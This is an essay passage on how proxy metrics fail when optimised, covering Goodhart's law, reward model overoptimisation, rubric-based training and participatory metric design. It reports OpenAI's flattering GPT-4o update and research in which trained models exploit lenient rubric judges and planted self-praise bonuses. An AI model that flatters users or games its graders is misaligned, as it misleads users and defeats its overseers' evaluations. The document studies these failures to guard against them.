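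The philosophers Anna Alexandrova and Daniel Haybron raised a different objection in 2016. They accept the logic of construct validation in principle, but argue that well-being researchers rely on a narrow set of statistical tests and avoid asking what well-being is.

This could happen with meaningful interaction. Suppose a questionnaire has items about laughing together, feeling relaxed, enjoying the conversation and talking about something painful. The first three correlate well with each other, but the fourth does not. An analyst who wants a consistent scale drops the fourth item, which improves the statistics but also changes the concept without any discussion. The scale now gives a low score to the woman who phones her father about her illness, although hardly anyone would say her call was less meaningful than an evening of jokes.

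In Cronbach and Meehl's defence, they warned that high internal consistency may lower validity, and that consistency supports a measure only if the theory of the construct predicts it. They also required researchers to state their theory clearly enough for others to reject it. On this defence, the analyst has misapplied the method. But the objection was about practice, and the 29 tasks without a proper definition suggest that practice has not improved much with language models.

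Another reply is that people can learn what a concept is by measuring it. Cronbach and Meehl's example is temperature, which began as the feeling that some things are hotter than others. The height of a column of mercury matched that feeling and varied more regularly, and physicists eventually explained both with a theory of moving particles. People now trust the thermometer over their hands. Perhaps a measure of meaningful interaction could come to be trusted in the same way, but so far no comparable theory supports one. If a metric gave a low score to a conversation that both people said had mattered to them, it would be hard to justify believing the metric.

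## Why a good proxy fails when it is optimised

A proxy for a social value can follow that value closely until people start using it to make decisions. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical pattern tends to break down once somebody uses it for control. This is the original form of Goodhart's law.

Goodhart's law does not explain why the pattern breaks down. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, which often occur together.

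Regressional Goodhart happens because high scores are partly due to luck. A video service that shows the ten videos with the best predicted ratings will tend to pick videos that its model has overrated, so viewers will like them less than the model predicts.

In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes the proxy to values where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of answer length. If the longer answers in a chat assistant's training data are always better, a model may learn that longer is better without limit, and the assistant ends up rambling.

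Causal Goodhart arises when the proxy and the goal are correlated but raising the proxy doesn't raise the goal. Close friends comment on each other's posts more than acquaintances do. If an app adds a button that posts a ready-made "congratulations", it will get more comments without bringing anyone closer.

Adversarial Goodhart requires other actors with their own goals, such as the political parties that said they had adapted to MSI by attacking their opponents.

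### Selecting for luck

The regressional case is simple enough to calculate. Suppose a proxy score is the sum of an item's true value and some noise. The two are independent, and both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of zero. Then:

expected value = score × variance of value ÷ (variance of value + variance of noise)

If the two variances are equal, the fraction is one half, so an item that scores 4 has an expected value of 2, and noise accounts for the other 2 points on average. An item could reach 4 through value alone or noise alone, but a moderate amount of each is much more likely. If the noise had three times the variance of the value, the expected value would be 1.

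A company that selects on this proxy will be disappointed, but the selection won't do any harm, because a higher score always means a higher expected value. Gao and colleagues point out that if this were the only mechanism, true value would never fall as the proxy rose.

That reassurance depends on how the noise is distributed. Very large errors are rare under a normal distribution, but some real errors are enormous, as when a network of fake accounts gives a dull post ten thousand likes. Heavy-tailed distributions produce such extreme values much more often than normal distributions do. The table shows the average true value of the items that score above each cut-off. True value is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The normal noise has the same distribution, while the heavy-tailed noise is always at least 1 and exceeds any larger number x with probability 1/x².

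| Cut-off | Normal noise | Heavy-tailed noise |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.02 |

About one item in a hundred scores above 10 when the noise is heavy-tailed, compared with almost none when it is normal. Nearly all of these high scores come from a single huge error. Good and bad items are equally likely to have such an error, so a company that showed only items scoring above 100 would do about as well by choosing at random.

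*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves the general result that if the error is independent of value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average value of the selected items falls back to the average of all items as the cut-off rises. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) adds that when the error follows a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's, the proxy and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores. Accordingly, a stricter cut-off does worse than a lenient one in the right-hand column.

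Kwa and colleagues concede that error and value are probably not independent in practice. A company can still look for warning signs in how its scores are distributed. Facebook's ranking scores averaged a few hundred but occasionally reached a billion, which should have caused concern, even though a high score is not in itself an error.

### Leaving out something people care about

So far the proxy has measured the whole value, with errors. A proxy can also measure part of the value perfectly and ignore the rest. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this case.

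In their model, the world has several attributes, and people prefer more of each. A limited resource, such as users' attention, restricts how much of the attributes can exist at once. The designer gives the system an objective that includes only some of the attributes. The system then changes the world step by step, raising the objective as far as the resource allows.

One of their examples is a feed whose four attributes are advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity, and community well-being. True value is the sum of the four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the objective. Suppose, for illustration, that the feed starts with 1 point each for revenue and engagement quality and 7 points each for diversity and well-being.

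| Stage | Revenue and quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Objective | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The objective rises at every stage, while true value rises and then falls below where it began. As long as any well-being is left, the system can give up a little of it and use the attention this frees to earn more revenue. Because the objective includes the added revenue but not the lost well-being, the process can stop only when the omitted attributes have reached their minimum. Choosing a different pair of attributes would not have helped, because every pair in this example eventually leads to a loss.

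Here the minimum is zero, which limits the damage. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if an omitted attribute can fall far enough, continued optimisation eventually lowers true value below any given level. The theorem also requires, roughly, that pushing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. This holds, for example, if each extra unit of an attribute adds less and less value relative to the resources it uses.

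The theorem describes what happens when optimisation continues without limit, which no ranking team does. Over the first half of the optimisation shown in the table, the incomplete objective did a lot of good. The model also assumes that attributes compete. If diverse posts drew more comments, a system built to increase comments would increase diversity too, at least until no more diversity could be gained that way. But people's time and attention are limited, so some competition seems unavoidable.

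Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then let the designers inspect the world at regular intervals and change the objective or switch the system off. This alone guarantees nothing, because in the worst case the system destroys much diversity for a trivial gain in revenue, and the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. They therefore also assume that the system is efficient, meaning that it reduces an omitted attribute only when doing so frees resources for an attribute in the objective.

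With that assumption, designers can guarantee an improvement over a short distance, but only if they choose the attributes that currently add the most value per unit of resource. At the start of the example these are revenue and quality, because there is little of either. When all four attributes are at 5, none deserves priority. Past that point diversity and well-being add more, so the original objective is no longer right and the designers should replace it.

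To do this they must know how much well-being there is, and they probably left it out of the objective because they could not measure it. Measuring it is easier for a review every few months, which could use a survey that would be far too slow and expensive for ranking.

### Optimising a model of people's preferences

The companies that build chat assistants want helpful answers, and people recognise a helpful answer more easily than they define one. So the companies show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. From many such comparisons they train a reward model, which gives every answer a score. In the usual version, the scores predict people's choices as follows:

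probability that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If A scores one point more than B, the model predicts that 73 per cent of people will prefer A. The company then trains the assistant to write answers with higher scores.

A reward model can be accurate on average and still be a poor target for optimisation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, explains that optimisation can concentrate on answers that the model scores far too high. Such answers may be so rare in ordinary use that they hardly affect average accuracy.

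Gao and colleagues measured the effect in 2022 with models from the GPT-3 family. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of them to train smaller reward models as proxies. They then optimised answers against each proxy and used the gold model to check whether the answers had improved.

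They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself so that it produces high-scoring answers more often. They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, which expresses how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original one. If d is the square root of this divergence, the gold score follows these curves:

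best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

The coefficient α determines the early gains, and β determines how soon they turn into losses. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. With the invented coefficients α = 1 and β = 0.25, keeping the best of 10 answers raises the gold score by 0.83, and keeping the best of 147 raises it by 1.00, the maximum for this proxy. Keeping the best of 60,000 raises it by only 0.66.

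Gao and colleagues derived the best-of-n formula from tests with up to 1,000 answers, then used it to predict the results for up to 60,000, which makes it much more convincing than a curve fitted afterwards. Larger reward models had a smaller β. Training on more comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 learned almost nothing. They attribute the eventual fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, because heavily optimised answers no longer resemble the ones the reward model was trained on.

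No person judged any of these answers. The experiment measures how far a proxy drifts from its labels, but not mistakes in the labels themselves, such as a judge choosing an answer that only looks correct.

Later research has extended the curves without removing that limitation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) add the amount of preference data to the scaling law. Their version explains 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in tests with much newer models, but a large reward model again supplied the feedback.

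### The flattering version of GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, and their relative weights shape the result. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company says the signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer. OpenAI believes the changes in the update, taken together, weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

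The thumbs data is only part of the explanation. The update also included changes to memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI calls its assessment early and gives no weights or figures, so readers cannot tell how much each change contributed.

When user ratings stand in for answer quality, the failure looks like causal Goodhart, in which a proxy is correlated with the goal but raising the proxy does not advance the goal. A good answer tends to please the person who asked, but making an answer more pleasing does not make it better. This can happen without anyone trying to exploit the rating buttons.

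The company's checks before the launch mostly looked fine. Its standard evaluations gave good results, and users in a small A/B test, which compares the new version with the old one, seemed to like the update. Such tests rely partly on thumbs ratings, which the training had just increased, so a good result was weak evidence that the answers had improved.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no sycophancy evaluation to check this, and it decided to launch because the users in the test had responded well. By Sunday, 27 April, it was clear that the launch had been a mistake. Staff changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

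In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first public explanation, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. A few days later it also promised to block launches over behaviour problems, such as deception or personality, even when the A/B tests look good. The second promise is probably more useful, because the testers' impressions were the only evidence before the launch that did not come from a metric.

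### Training against written rubrics

A program can check the answer to a sum, but not whether medical advice is complete and clear. Developers now often use rubrics to train models on such qualities. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one question, and a language model judges which criteria an answer meets. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats checking a sum as a special case, a rubric with a single criterion.

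Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use this formula:

reward = (weights of desired features present + weights of undesired features absent) ÷ sum of all weights

Suppose someone asks about chest pain. The rubric gives 5 points for advising an ambulance if the pain spreads to the arm, 3 for naming two other common causes, and 2 for not recommending a dose of any drug. An answer that mentions the ambulance, names one cause and recommends no drug earns a reward of (5 + 2) ÷ 10, or 0.7. A careless judge might also award the 3 points for the single cause, which would raise the reward to 1.

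Mahmoud and colleagues found that training exploits this kind of carelessness. They trained a model on medical and scientific questions with either a weak or a strong judge, and had a panel of three leading models grade the same answers. At each checkpoint, they calculated what share, by weight, of the criteria newly credited by the training judge the whole panel rejected. With the weak judge, that share rose during training from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 28 per cent. The most common error, about a third of the total, was to credit a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part.

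A better judge does not help if the rubric is incomplete. When the panel compared answers using the rubric, it preferred the medical model trained with the strong judge to the original model on 85.8 per cent of questions, but without the rubric it preferred the original on 78.4 per cent. Training improved completeness by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale but reduced factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

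The result resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's feed. About 90 per cent of the weight in the rubrics rewarded answers for containing something, because it is easier to list the facts an answer should include than every way it might mislead, and the model learned to include more. Mahmoud and colleagues describe this explanation as correlational, and they trained each model only once. Language models rather than people judged these comparisons. Such judges are known to favour long answers, which makes their preference for the shorter originals more persuasive.

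In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately made their judge faulty by adding a bonus whenever an answer had a certain irrelevant feature, such as self-praise. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight combinations of feature and task. One model scored 42.8 on a medical benchmark before any training. Training it on health questions without the bonus raised its score to 47.4, but the same training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

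Exploitation began earlier when the feature tended to appear in good answers from the start. This pattern comes from only six runs, but it makes sense because training for good answers then also makes the feature more common. This is a problem for anyone who relies on validation before launch, because a feature that correlates well with quality may be among the first to fail.

### Remedies

A guardrail metric tracks an omitted attribute, and a change must not worsen it beyond a set limit, however much the change improves the main metric. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the omitted attributes stay constant, an objective that values the remaining attributes as people do can rise only when true value rises. The limit must also be well chosen. In the feed example, requiring diversity and well-being to stay at 7 would have prevented any improvement, because all the available attention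 was already in use. Requiring them to stay above 5 would have led to the best point.

Guardrails are also proxies, with the same kinds of error, and they miss small losses that accumulate. If each of fifty launches lowers well-being by 0.2 per cent, no single test is likely to detect the drop, but the total loss is almost 10 per cent.

Limits on optimisation work against extremal Goodhart by stopping the system before it reaches conditions in which the proxy is unreliable, but they don't improve the proxy. The usual limit in training chat assistants is a penalty on KL divergence, which Gao and colleagues found had the same effect as stopping early. A developer needs evidence other than the proxy to choose the stopping point. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with the weak judge, the reward kept rising until the end or nearly the end, while the panel's scores peaked around the middle.

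One suggested alternative to a panel uses fewer resources and estimates how closely the model's ordinary answers resemble those it writes when given the rubric. In every run, this resemblance peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's scores.

A limit on KL divergence from the original model fails when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that a model can then raise its average reward without limit while barely differing from the original, by very rarely producing an answer with an enormous score. Capping the score prevents this. The two reward models they tested seemed to have light tails, so the danger may be mostly theoretical for current chat assistants.

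Using several measures reduces the effect of luck. If two proxies have independent noise, each with the same variance as the value, an item that averages 4 across them has an expected value of 2.67, compared with 2 for an item that scores 4 on a single proxy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) applies this idea to reward models. But averaging does not remove errors that the measures share, and reward models trained on the same people's choices will all reflect those people's preference for flattery. Adding a measure can also make results worse, as OpenAI found when new signals weakened the influence of a better one.

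Two recent methods are meant to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random subset of the criteria from the reward at each training step, so that the model never optimises against one fixed list for long. Removing 30 to 50 per cent of the criteria worked best. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training. Random removal seems unlikely to help when the rubric omits a quality, whereas a repair could add the missing criterion if somebody noticed the gap.

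Fresh human checks keep a reward model up to date with the assistant's current answers, so they too work mainly against extremal Goodhart. Under some simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing the same amount of optimisation into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds β × d × log k to the gold score. Sixteen rounds therefore add only twice as much as four. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, found that overoptimisation tended to decrease over repeated rounds in a simulated setting. A survey of the field, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reports that the gains diminish from one round to the next.

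Fresh checks help only if the people doing them can recognise the problem. OpenAI had plenty of fresh human feedback from thumbs ratings, but it was the expert testers who noticed that something was wrong, perhaps because they knew how the model was supposed to behave and were not asking it for advice about their own lives.

Long-run holdout groups catch effects that take time to appear. Keeping a few thousand users on the old version of an assistant for six months could show whether the others had come to rely on flattery or tired of it. It would also reveal the combined effect of fifty small losses. But six months is a long time to wait when a model is telling people to act on impulse, and OpenAI saw its mistake after only a weekend of watching users.

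Holdout groups are poor at detecting adversarial Goodhart, because publishers who adapt to the new ranking also change what the holdout group reads. A platform could keep the old ranking for a whole country where publishers write mainly for local readers, but it would then have few countries to compare, and they would differ in many other ways. The most promising remedy against people who study the proxy to exploit it may be to keep changing the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also recommend this, for other reasons.

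### When a flawed proxy is better than none

Companies can still have good reason to use proxies. Manheim and Garrabrant note that in the regressional case, selecting on a noisy measure still raises the expected value of the goal. Suppose a recommender picks one item from a thousand, and the items' true values and the proxy's noise are normally distributed with equal variance. The expected true value is at the mean for a random item, about 2.3 standard deviations above it for the item with the highest proxy score, and about 3.2 above it for the best item.

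A feed has to show its posts in some order. Showing the newest first, the usual alternative to a ranking formula, is also a proxy, and it favours whoever posts most often. People who drop a metric and rely on their own judgement also make errors, which are harder to examine because nobody writes them down.

The defence is strongest when the optimisation is mild. Gao and colleagues' curves rise before they fall, so a modest amount of optimisation against a poor reward model still does some good. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical model lost a quarter of its gain on an outside benchmark after training for too long with the weak judge, but it still scored higher than the original model. However, that benchmark also uses rubrics, and the panel preferred the original model's answers when it judged without one. A developer would therefore have concluded that the flawed proxy was better than none from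 the benchmark alone, but worse than none from the panel's verdict alone.

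## Who decides what the value means

The rubrics in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment mostly rewarded answers for including things. A patient who wanted two clear sentences might complain that the model had been trained on the wrong idea of "helpful", and a doctor who wanted every warning included might disagree. Anyone who writes a metric takes a side in this kind of dispute. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) observes that even people who fully share a moral principle tend to disagree about the metrics, thresholds and trade-offs that an algorithm needs.

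In most companies, the product team decides what a value means. Stray and colleagues argue that platforms tend to fix the problems their designers notice, which favours the designers' own moral views. Facebook surveyed thousands of users about which content they found meaningful. But as Partnership on AI's *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics* points out, the company did not ask them whether meaningful interaction was the right thing to measure.

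### Political diversity in a news feed

Many people want news recommenders to offer political diversity, but they disagree about what it means. Suppose a news site has room for one more article in the feed of a man who votes for the governing party. The article will be about a rent cap, which his party supports. The editors could define diversity as exposure to opposing parties, the presence of minority voices, or constructive disagreement, in which people answer each other's arguments. The scores below are invented and run from 0 to 1.

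| Article | Opposing parties | Minority voices | Constructive disagreement | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposition leader attacks the cap | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.37 |
| Refugee tenants explain why they support it | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.43 |
| Two economists from the governing party dispute its cost | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.30 |
| Report on a council hearing | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.50 |

Each definition puts a different article in the feed. Averaging the scores selects the article on the council hearing but doesn't avoid the dispute, because equal weights imply that hearing from refugees matters as much as hearing from the opposition.

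The differences grow over a whole feed. If the site rewards exposure to opposing parties, the reader will get many opposition columns and may never hear from groups that both parties ignore. If it counts minority voices, he may hear only from people who agree with him about the cap. Rewarding constructive disagreement favours calm, articulate writers over tenants who are furious, perhaps with good reason. Each metric could be a valid measure of its own definition, so the editors can't use validation to choose among them.

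### Leaving it to experts

Psychologists have spent decades developing indicators of well-being, and governments already use them. Many surveys ask people how satisfied they are with their lives as a whole these days. According to Partnership on AI, the answers depend little on passing moods, work similarly across countries and seem to match how people make major life decisions. The OECD's Better Life Index also covers subjects such as income, health and community involvement, and the engineering body IEEE has compiled indicators for teams that build AI products. A team that uses these indicators has a much better starting point than Facebook's staff, who had little more than a month to decide how much a comment should count.

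Experts can also consider people who never use the product. A shopping site could account for the carbon footprint of its recommendations, although few shoppers would think to ask for that.

The usual objection is that this is paternalistic. A company that steers people towards greater life satisfaction has decided on their behalf that it matters more than, for example, being well informed about a war. Established indicators narrow the choice, but somebody still has to weigh health against community involvement. The team also needs a proxy that it can compute for every post, and people can dispute that choice too. Facebook started with well-being as its goal and ended up giving posts points for comments.

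Partnership on AI replies that large-scale optimisation is already happening and that there is little reason to think inaction would be better. This is a good argument for replacing clicks with something better, but it does not show that a company's experts should choose the replacement alone. In the same post, Partnership on AI says the people affected should be involved most when the company selects its well-being metric, but admits that nobody knows how to put such a question to a billion users.

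### A vote among the people affected

Lee and colleagues tried collective choice on a much smaller scale, with 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and canteens to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Its dispatchers chose the recipients by hand, and 20 per cent of the organisations received 70 per cent of the donations. The non-profit wanted an algorithm to balance equity (sending food where the need is greater) against efficiency (keeping drives short). The two conflict because donors are often in wealthier areas.

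The method had four steps:

1. From earlier interviews, the researchers selected eight factors, including travel time, the poverty rate and the number of weeks since the last donation.
2. Each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients, and a model learned how much weight that person gave to each factor.
3. Fifteen participants also wrote their own scoring rules, then chose whichever of the two models represented them better. Ten chose the learned model.
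4. For each donation, every participant's model ranked all the eligible recipients, and a Borda vote combined the rankings.

In a Borda vote over m options, a voter's first choice gets m − 1 points, the next gets m − 2, and the last gets none. All but one of the participants thought some groups should have more influence than others. On average, they gave staff 46 per cent of the votes, recipient organisations 24, volunteers 19 and donors 11.

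These weights can change the result. Suppose that three recipients are available and that everyone within a group agrees.

| Group (votes) | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff (46) | Nearby pantry | Large food bank | Distant shelter |
| Recipient organisations (24) | Distant shelter | Nearby pantry | Large food bank |
| Volunteers (19) | Distant shelter | Nearby pantry | Large food bank |
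| Donors (11) | Distant shelter | Large food bank | Nearby pantry |

The nearby pantry beats the shelter by 135 points (2 × 46 + 24 + 19) to 108. If each group had 25 votes, the shelter would win by 150 to 100. Members therefore have to agree on how much each person's view counts before they can vote on what equity means.

People's answers also depend on how researchers ask. One staff member emphasised poverty and income when she wrote her rules, but travel time when she compared pairs, because comparing pairs made her think of daily operations. She chose the model built from her comparisons.

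*WeBuildAI* reports a test of the finished algorithm on 1,760 past donations. The algorithm distributed donations more evenly than the human dispatchers had, with a Gini index of 42 compared with 68. The index is 0 when every organisation receives the same number of donations and 100 when one receives them all. The algorithm also sent food to poorer areas than the dispatchers had, and reduced the median distance from 6.15 miles to 5.5.

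These results are encouraging, but they come from a simulation, so no volunteer had to accept the trips. The researchers also did not compare the algorithm with one that staff or experts had designed alone. Choosing recipients at random gave an even lower Gini index, 32, so much of the improvement in equality may have come from ending the dispatchers' habit of choosing organisations they remembered.

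The evidence about trust is more relevant to the case for participation. Participants said that including several groups made the algorithm fairer, and staff learned that they had overestimated how much many volunteers cared about driving time. But one volunteer trusted the organisation less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty.

The people who ate the food had no vote. Employees of the recipient organisations represented their interests because, according to Lee and colleagues, these people knew little about how deliveries worked and the non-profit had no contact details for them. All but one of the participants were white. Another objection is that participants could choose only from the options offered. They could rank recipients but could not vote for more pantries in poor neighbourhoods. *What if I Don’t Like any of the Choices?*, a paper on algorithms that assign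 students to schools, argues that collecting individual preferences may hold back social justice.

Involving larger groups creates further difficulties. *The Right to AI* (2025) warns that repeated consultation without tangible results may tire people. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests Borda voting as one way to govern AI systems built from many contributors' models, but its researchers ran their own systems centrally. If a news site's readers voted on whether diversity should include minority voices, the majority would decide how much attention minorities get.

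### Letting each user decide

If people want different things from a feed, perhaps each person could choose what theirs shows. One reader could ask for opposition columns and another for interviews with refugees. In December 2025 Instagram introduced "Your algorithm", which lets people adjust the topics that shape their recommended Reels. Meta has also introduced a control of the same name for Facebook's Feed and Reels, where users can add and manage topics. When they mark a post "Interested" or "Not interested", Facebook may ask them to explain in their own words. Recommendations then change during the same session.

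Facebook combines these requests with likes, comments, viewing and thousands of other signals. The requests let users tell the system more about what they want, but Meta's announcement doesn't describe any way to turn off the behavioural signals or change their weights.

*BONSAI* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that gives users more control over their Bluesky feeds. A user describes the feed she wants, and a language model turns the description into a list of sources and instructions about what to include or limit, which she can edit. The model then scores each post from 0 to 10 against the instructions. She also chooses how much relevance, recency and popularity should count. Her likes do not train the feed, although other people's likes affect popularity. The researchers still chose how to measure popularity, which they defined as likes + 3 × reposts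 + 2 × replies.

Fifteen people used the system for a median of 11 days and built 36 feeds. Many found new material or filtered out politics and outrage. Some said it was a relief to like a post without worrying about what the algorithm would infer from it. Annotators who checked posts from 14 of the feeds judged 70 per cent relevant to the user's instructions and thought 7 per cent should have been excluded.

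Setting up a feed also took work. Of the fifteen participants, four put in considerable effort and thought it worthwhile, and five were content after minimal edits. The other six were disappointed with their first feed and either stopped using it or built another. One participant said, "I'm very lazy and I want to be more in control". All but one of the participants were academics, so ordinary users may well be less patient. The study also had no comparison group. El Malki and colleagues warn of "user agency theatre", in which companies point to controls that few people use while continuing to rank by engagement.

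### Values that concern other people

Individual control works best when the choice mainly affects the person making it. If a man removes football from his feed, nobody else has much reason to object. Political diversity is different because some of its benefits go to other people. A refugee who writes about her eviction gains from readers outside her community, and a voter who understands the opposition may be less willing to support harsh measures against it.

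Stray and colleagues give a comparable example from navigation, where driving directions can create congestion in quiet neighbourhoods. Each driver gets the fastest route he asked for, but no driver's settings include what the residents want. Similarly, if a million readers each remove the articles they find uncomfortable, they may all get the feeds they want while the refugee loses most of her audience.

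Some users will choose to consider other people. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' sliders let people give caring more weight, and some Bonsai participants asked for sources they did not usually see. Writing the instructions can also make people reflect. One participant thought every feed creates an echo chamber but said it felt bad to write the rules for one. But another asked for neutral sources, added that "a bit of liberal bias is ok", and excluded conservative outlets.

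Individual control therefore serves these values only as far as users already hold them and are willing to act on them. A site could reserve a few places in every feed for articles chosen by a rule that readers and affected groups had agreed on, and let the user control the rest. That would limit the damage from purely private choices, but someone would still have to define diversity for the reserved places.

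### What European law makes platforms disclose

People can't dispute a definition they don't know about. Article 27 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language in their terms and conditions. Platforms must name at least the criteria that matter most in deciding what a user sees, give the reasons for their relative importance, and describe any options for changing the parameters. If a platform offers several ranking options, users must be able to switch between them at any time from the part of the interface that shows the ranked content.

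The article does not require platforms to publish numerical weights, the definition behind a label such as "meaningful", or evidence that a signal measures what its name suggests. It also does not cover the metrics managers use to decide which changes to launch. A platform with Facebook's 2018 formula could probably comply by explaining that it favours comments because conversation between friends matters to people. Its users would not learn that a long comment from a stranger earned as much as nine likes from friends. Other articles give regulators and approved researchers more access.

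Article 27 also does not require a platform to offer a choice of rankings. Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer at least one ranking that does not use profiling, but this does not give users a say in what "diversity" or "meaningful" should mean.

### When people adopt the metric as their own value

So far, people have disagreed about a metric because they have their own values to compare it with. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen worries that they may stop making the comparison. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes a person or group whose values are rich, subtle or still developing. An institution or technology presents a simplified version of those values, often a number, and that version comes to dominate their decisions without being adapted to their circumstances. For instance, someone joins Twitter to have fun and meet people but ends up caring more about likes and followers.

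People can use a metric without undergoing value capture. A man who counts his steps to get healthier is still in control if he checks after a few months whether he feels better, and stops counting when he doesn't. Someone can also be captured while her stated values stay the same. An academic may sincerely say she cares about truth but judge every article she writes by its citations.

Nguyen's argument that capture does harm runs roughly as follows:

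1. People and groups tend to flourish when they adjust their values in light of how life goes under them.
2. Large institutions need measures that mean the same thing everywhere and that staff can easily add up.
3. Such measures must therefore be narrow and rigid, and individuals cannot adjust them to their own circumstances.
4. In value capture, people let such a measure dominate their decisions as it stands.
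5. Therefore value capture tends to leave people with values that suit them less well, even if they agreed to it.

Nguyen supports premise 1 with his own experience of rock climbing. He was miserable when he tried to climb harder and harder routes, but flourished once he looked for elegant ones. The premise seems right as a tendency, but people can also adjust their values to excuse themselves. For example, a surgeon who decides that good surgery is whatever he enjoys doing would benefit from an external standard.

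For premises 2 and 3, Nguyen draws on the historian Theodore Porter's account of old English land measures. A hide was enough land to support a family, so its size depended on the soil and only local people could judge it. An acre is the same size everywhere, which suits a distant official but does not measure how many people the land can feed. A better metric will not solve this problem, because the same qualities that make it useful to an institution make it a poor fit for particular people.

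Premise 4 is an empirical claim, for which Nguyen relies on Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder's study of American law schools. The study found that a magazine's rankings came to dominate most prospective students' choices. Students used to work out what they wanted by comparing schools with different missions, such as corporate law or social activism. Nguyen accepts that some students were simply responding to employers who care about rankings, and that the schools may have changed their behavior because of incentives but kept their values. It can be hard for an outsider to tell whether a metric has captured someone's values or the person is following it for prudent reasons. When Zuckerberg would not accept a material loss of MSI to reduce harmful reshares, he may have come to equate the points with meaningful interaction, or he may have wanted people to keep commenting for commercial reasons.

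One reply is that unmeasured values lose out to measured ones. Nguyen's opening story seems to support this. Two friends of a relative skipped operas and dinners on holiday because they had not walked enough steps, and he remarks that "there was no Artbit or Friendbit to compete". Drawing on the political scientist James Scott, he says that institutions cannot see or act on what their metrics leave out. If a product team refuses to measure well-being because any number would oversimplify it, the team will probably favor viewing time over well-being at every launch meeting.

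Nguyen could answer that a Friendbit would count dinners, and the couple would then hurry through them to reach their target. The Human Development Index, the United Nations' ranking of countries by quality of life, was meant to measure more than income. Its makers published it with a long report on its limitations, but according to Sally Engle Merry, an anthropologist Nguyen cites, governments largely ignored the report and worked to improve their rank.

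The reply is convincing about institutions, which need some measure of well-being to protect it. Nguyen's argument is more convincing about the people who use the measure, because they can consult it without adopting it as their own value. A product team that did this would regularly check, as Partnership on AI recommends, whether the metric still serves the value, and would be free to replace it. This is difficult if managers judge the team by that metric.
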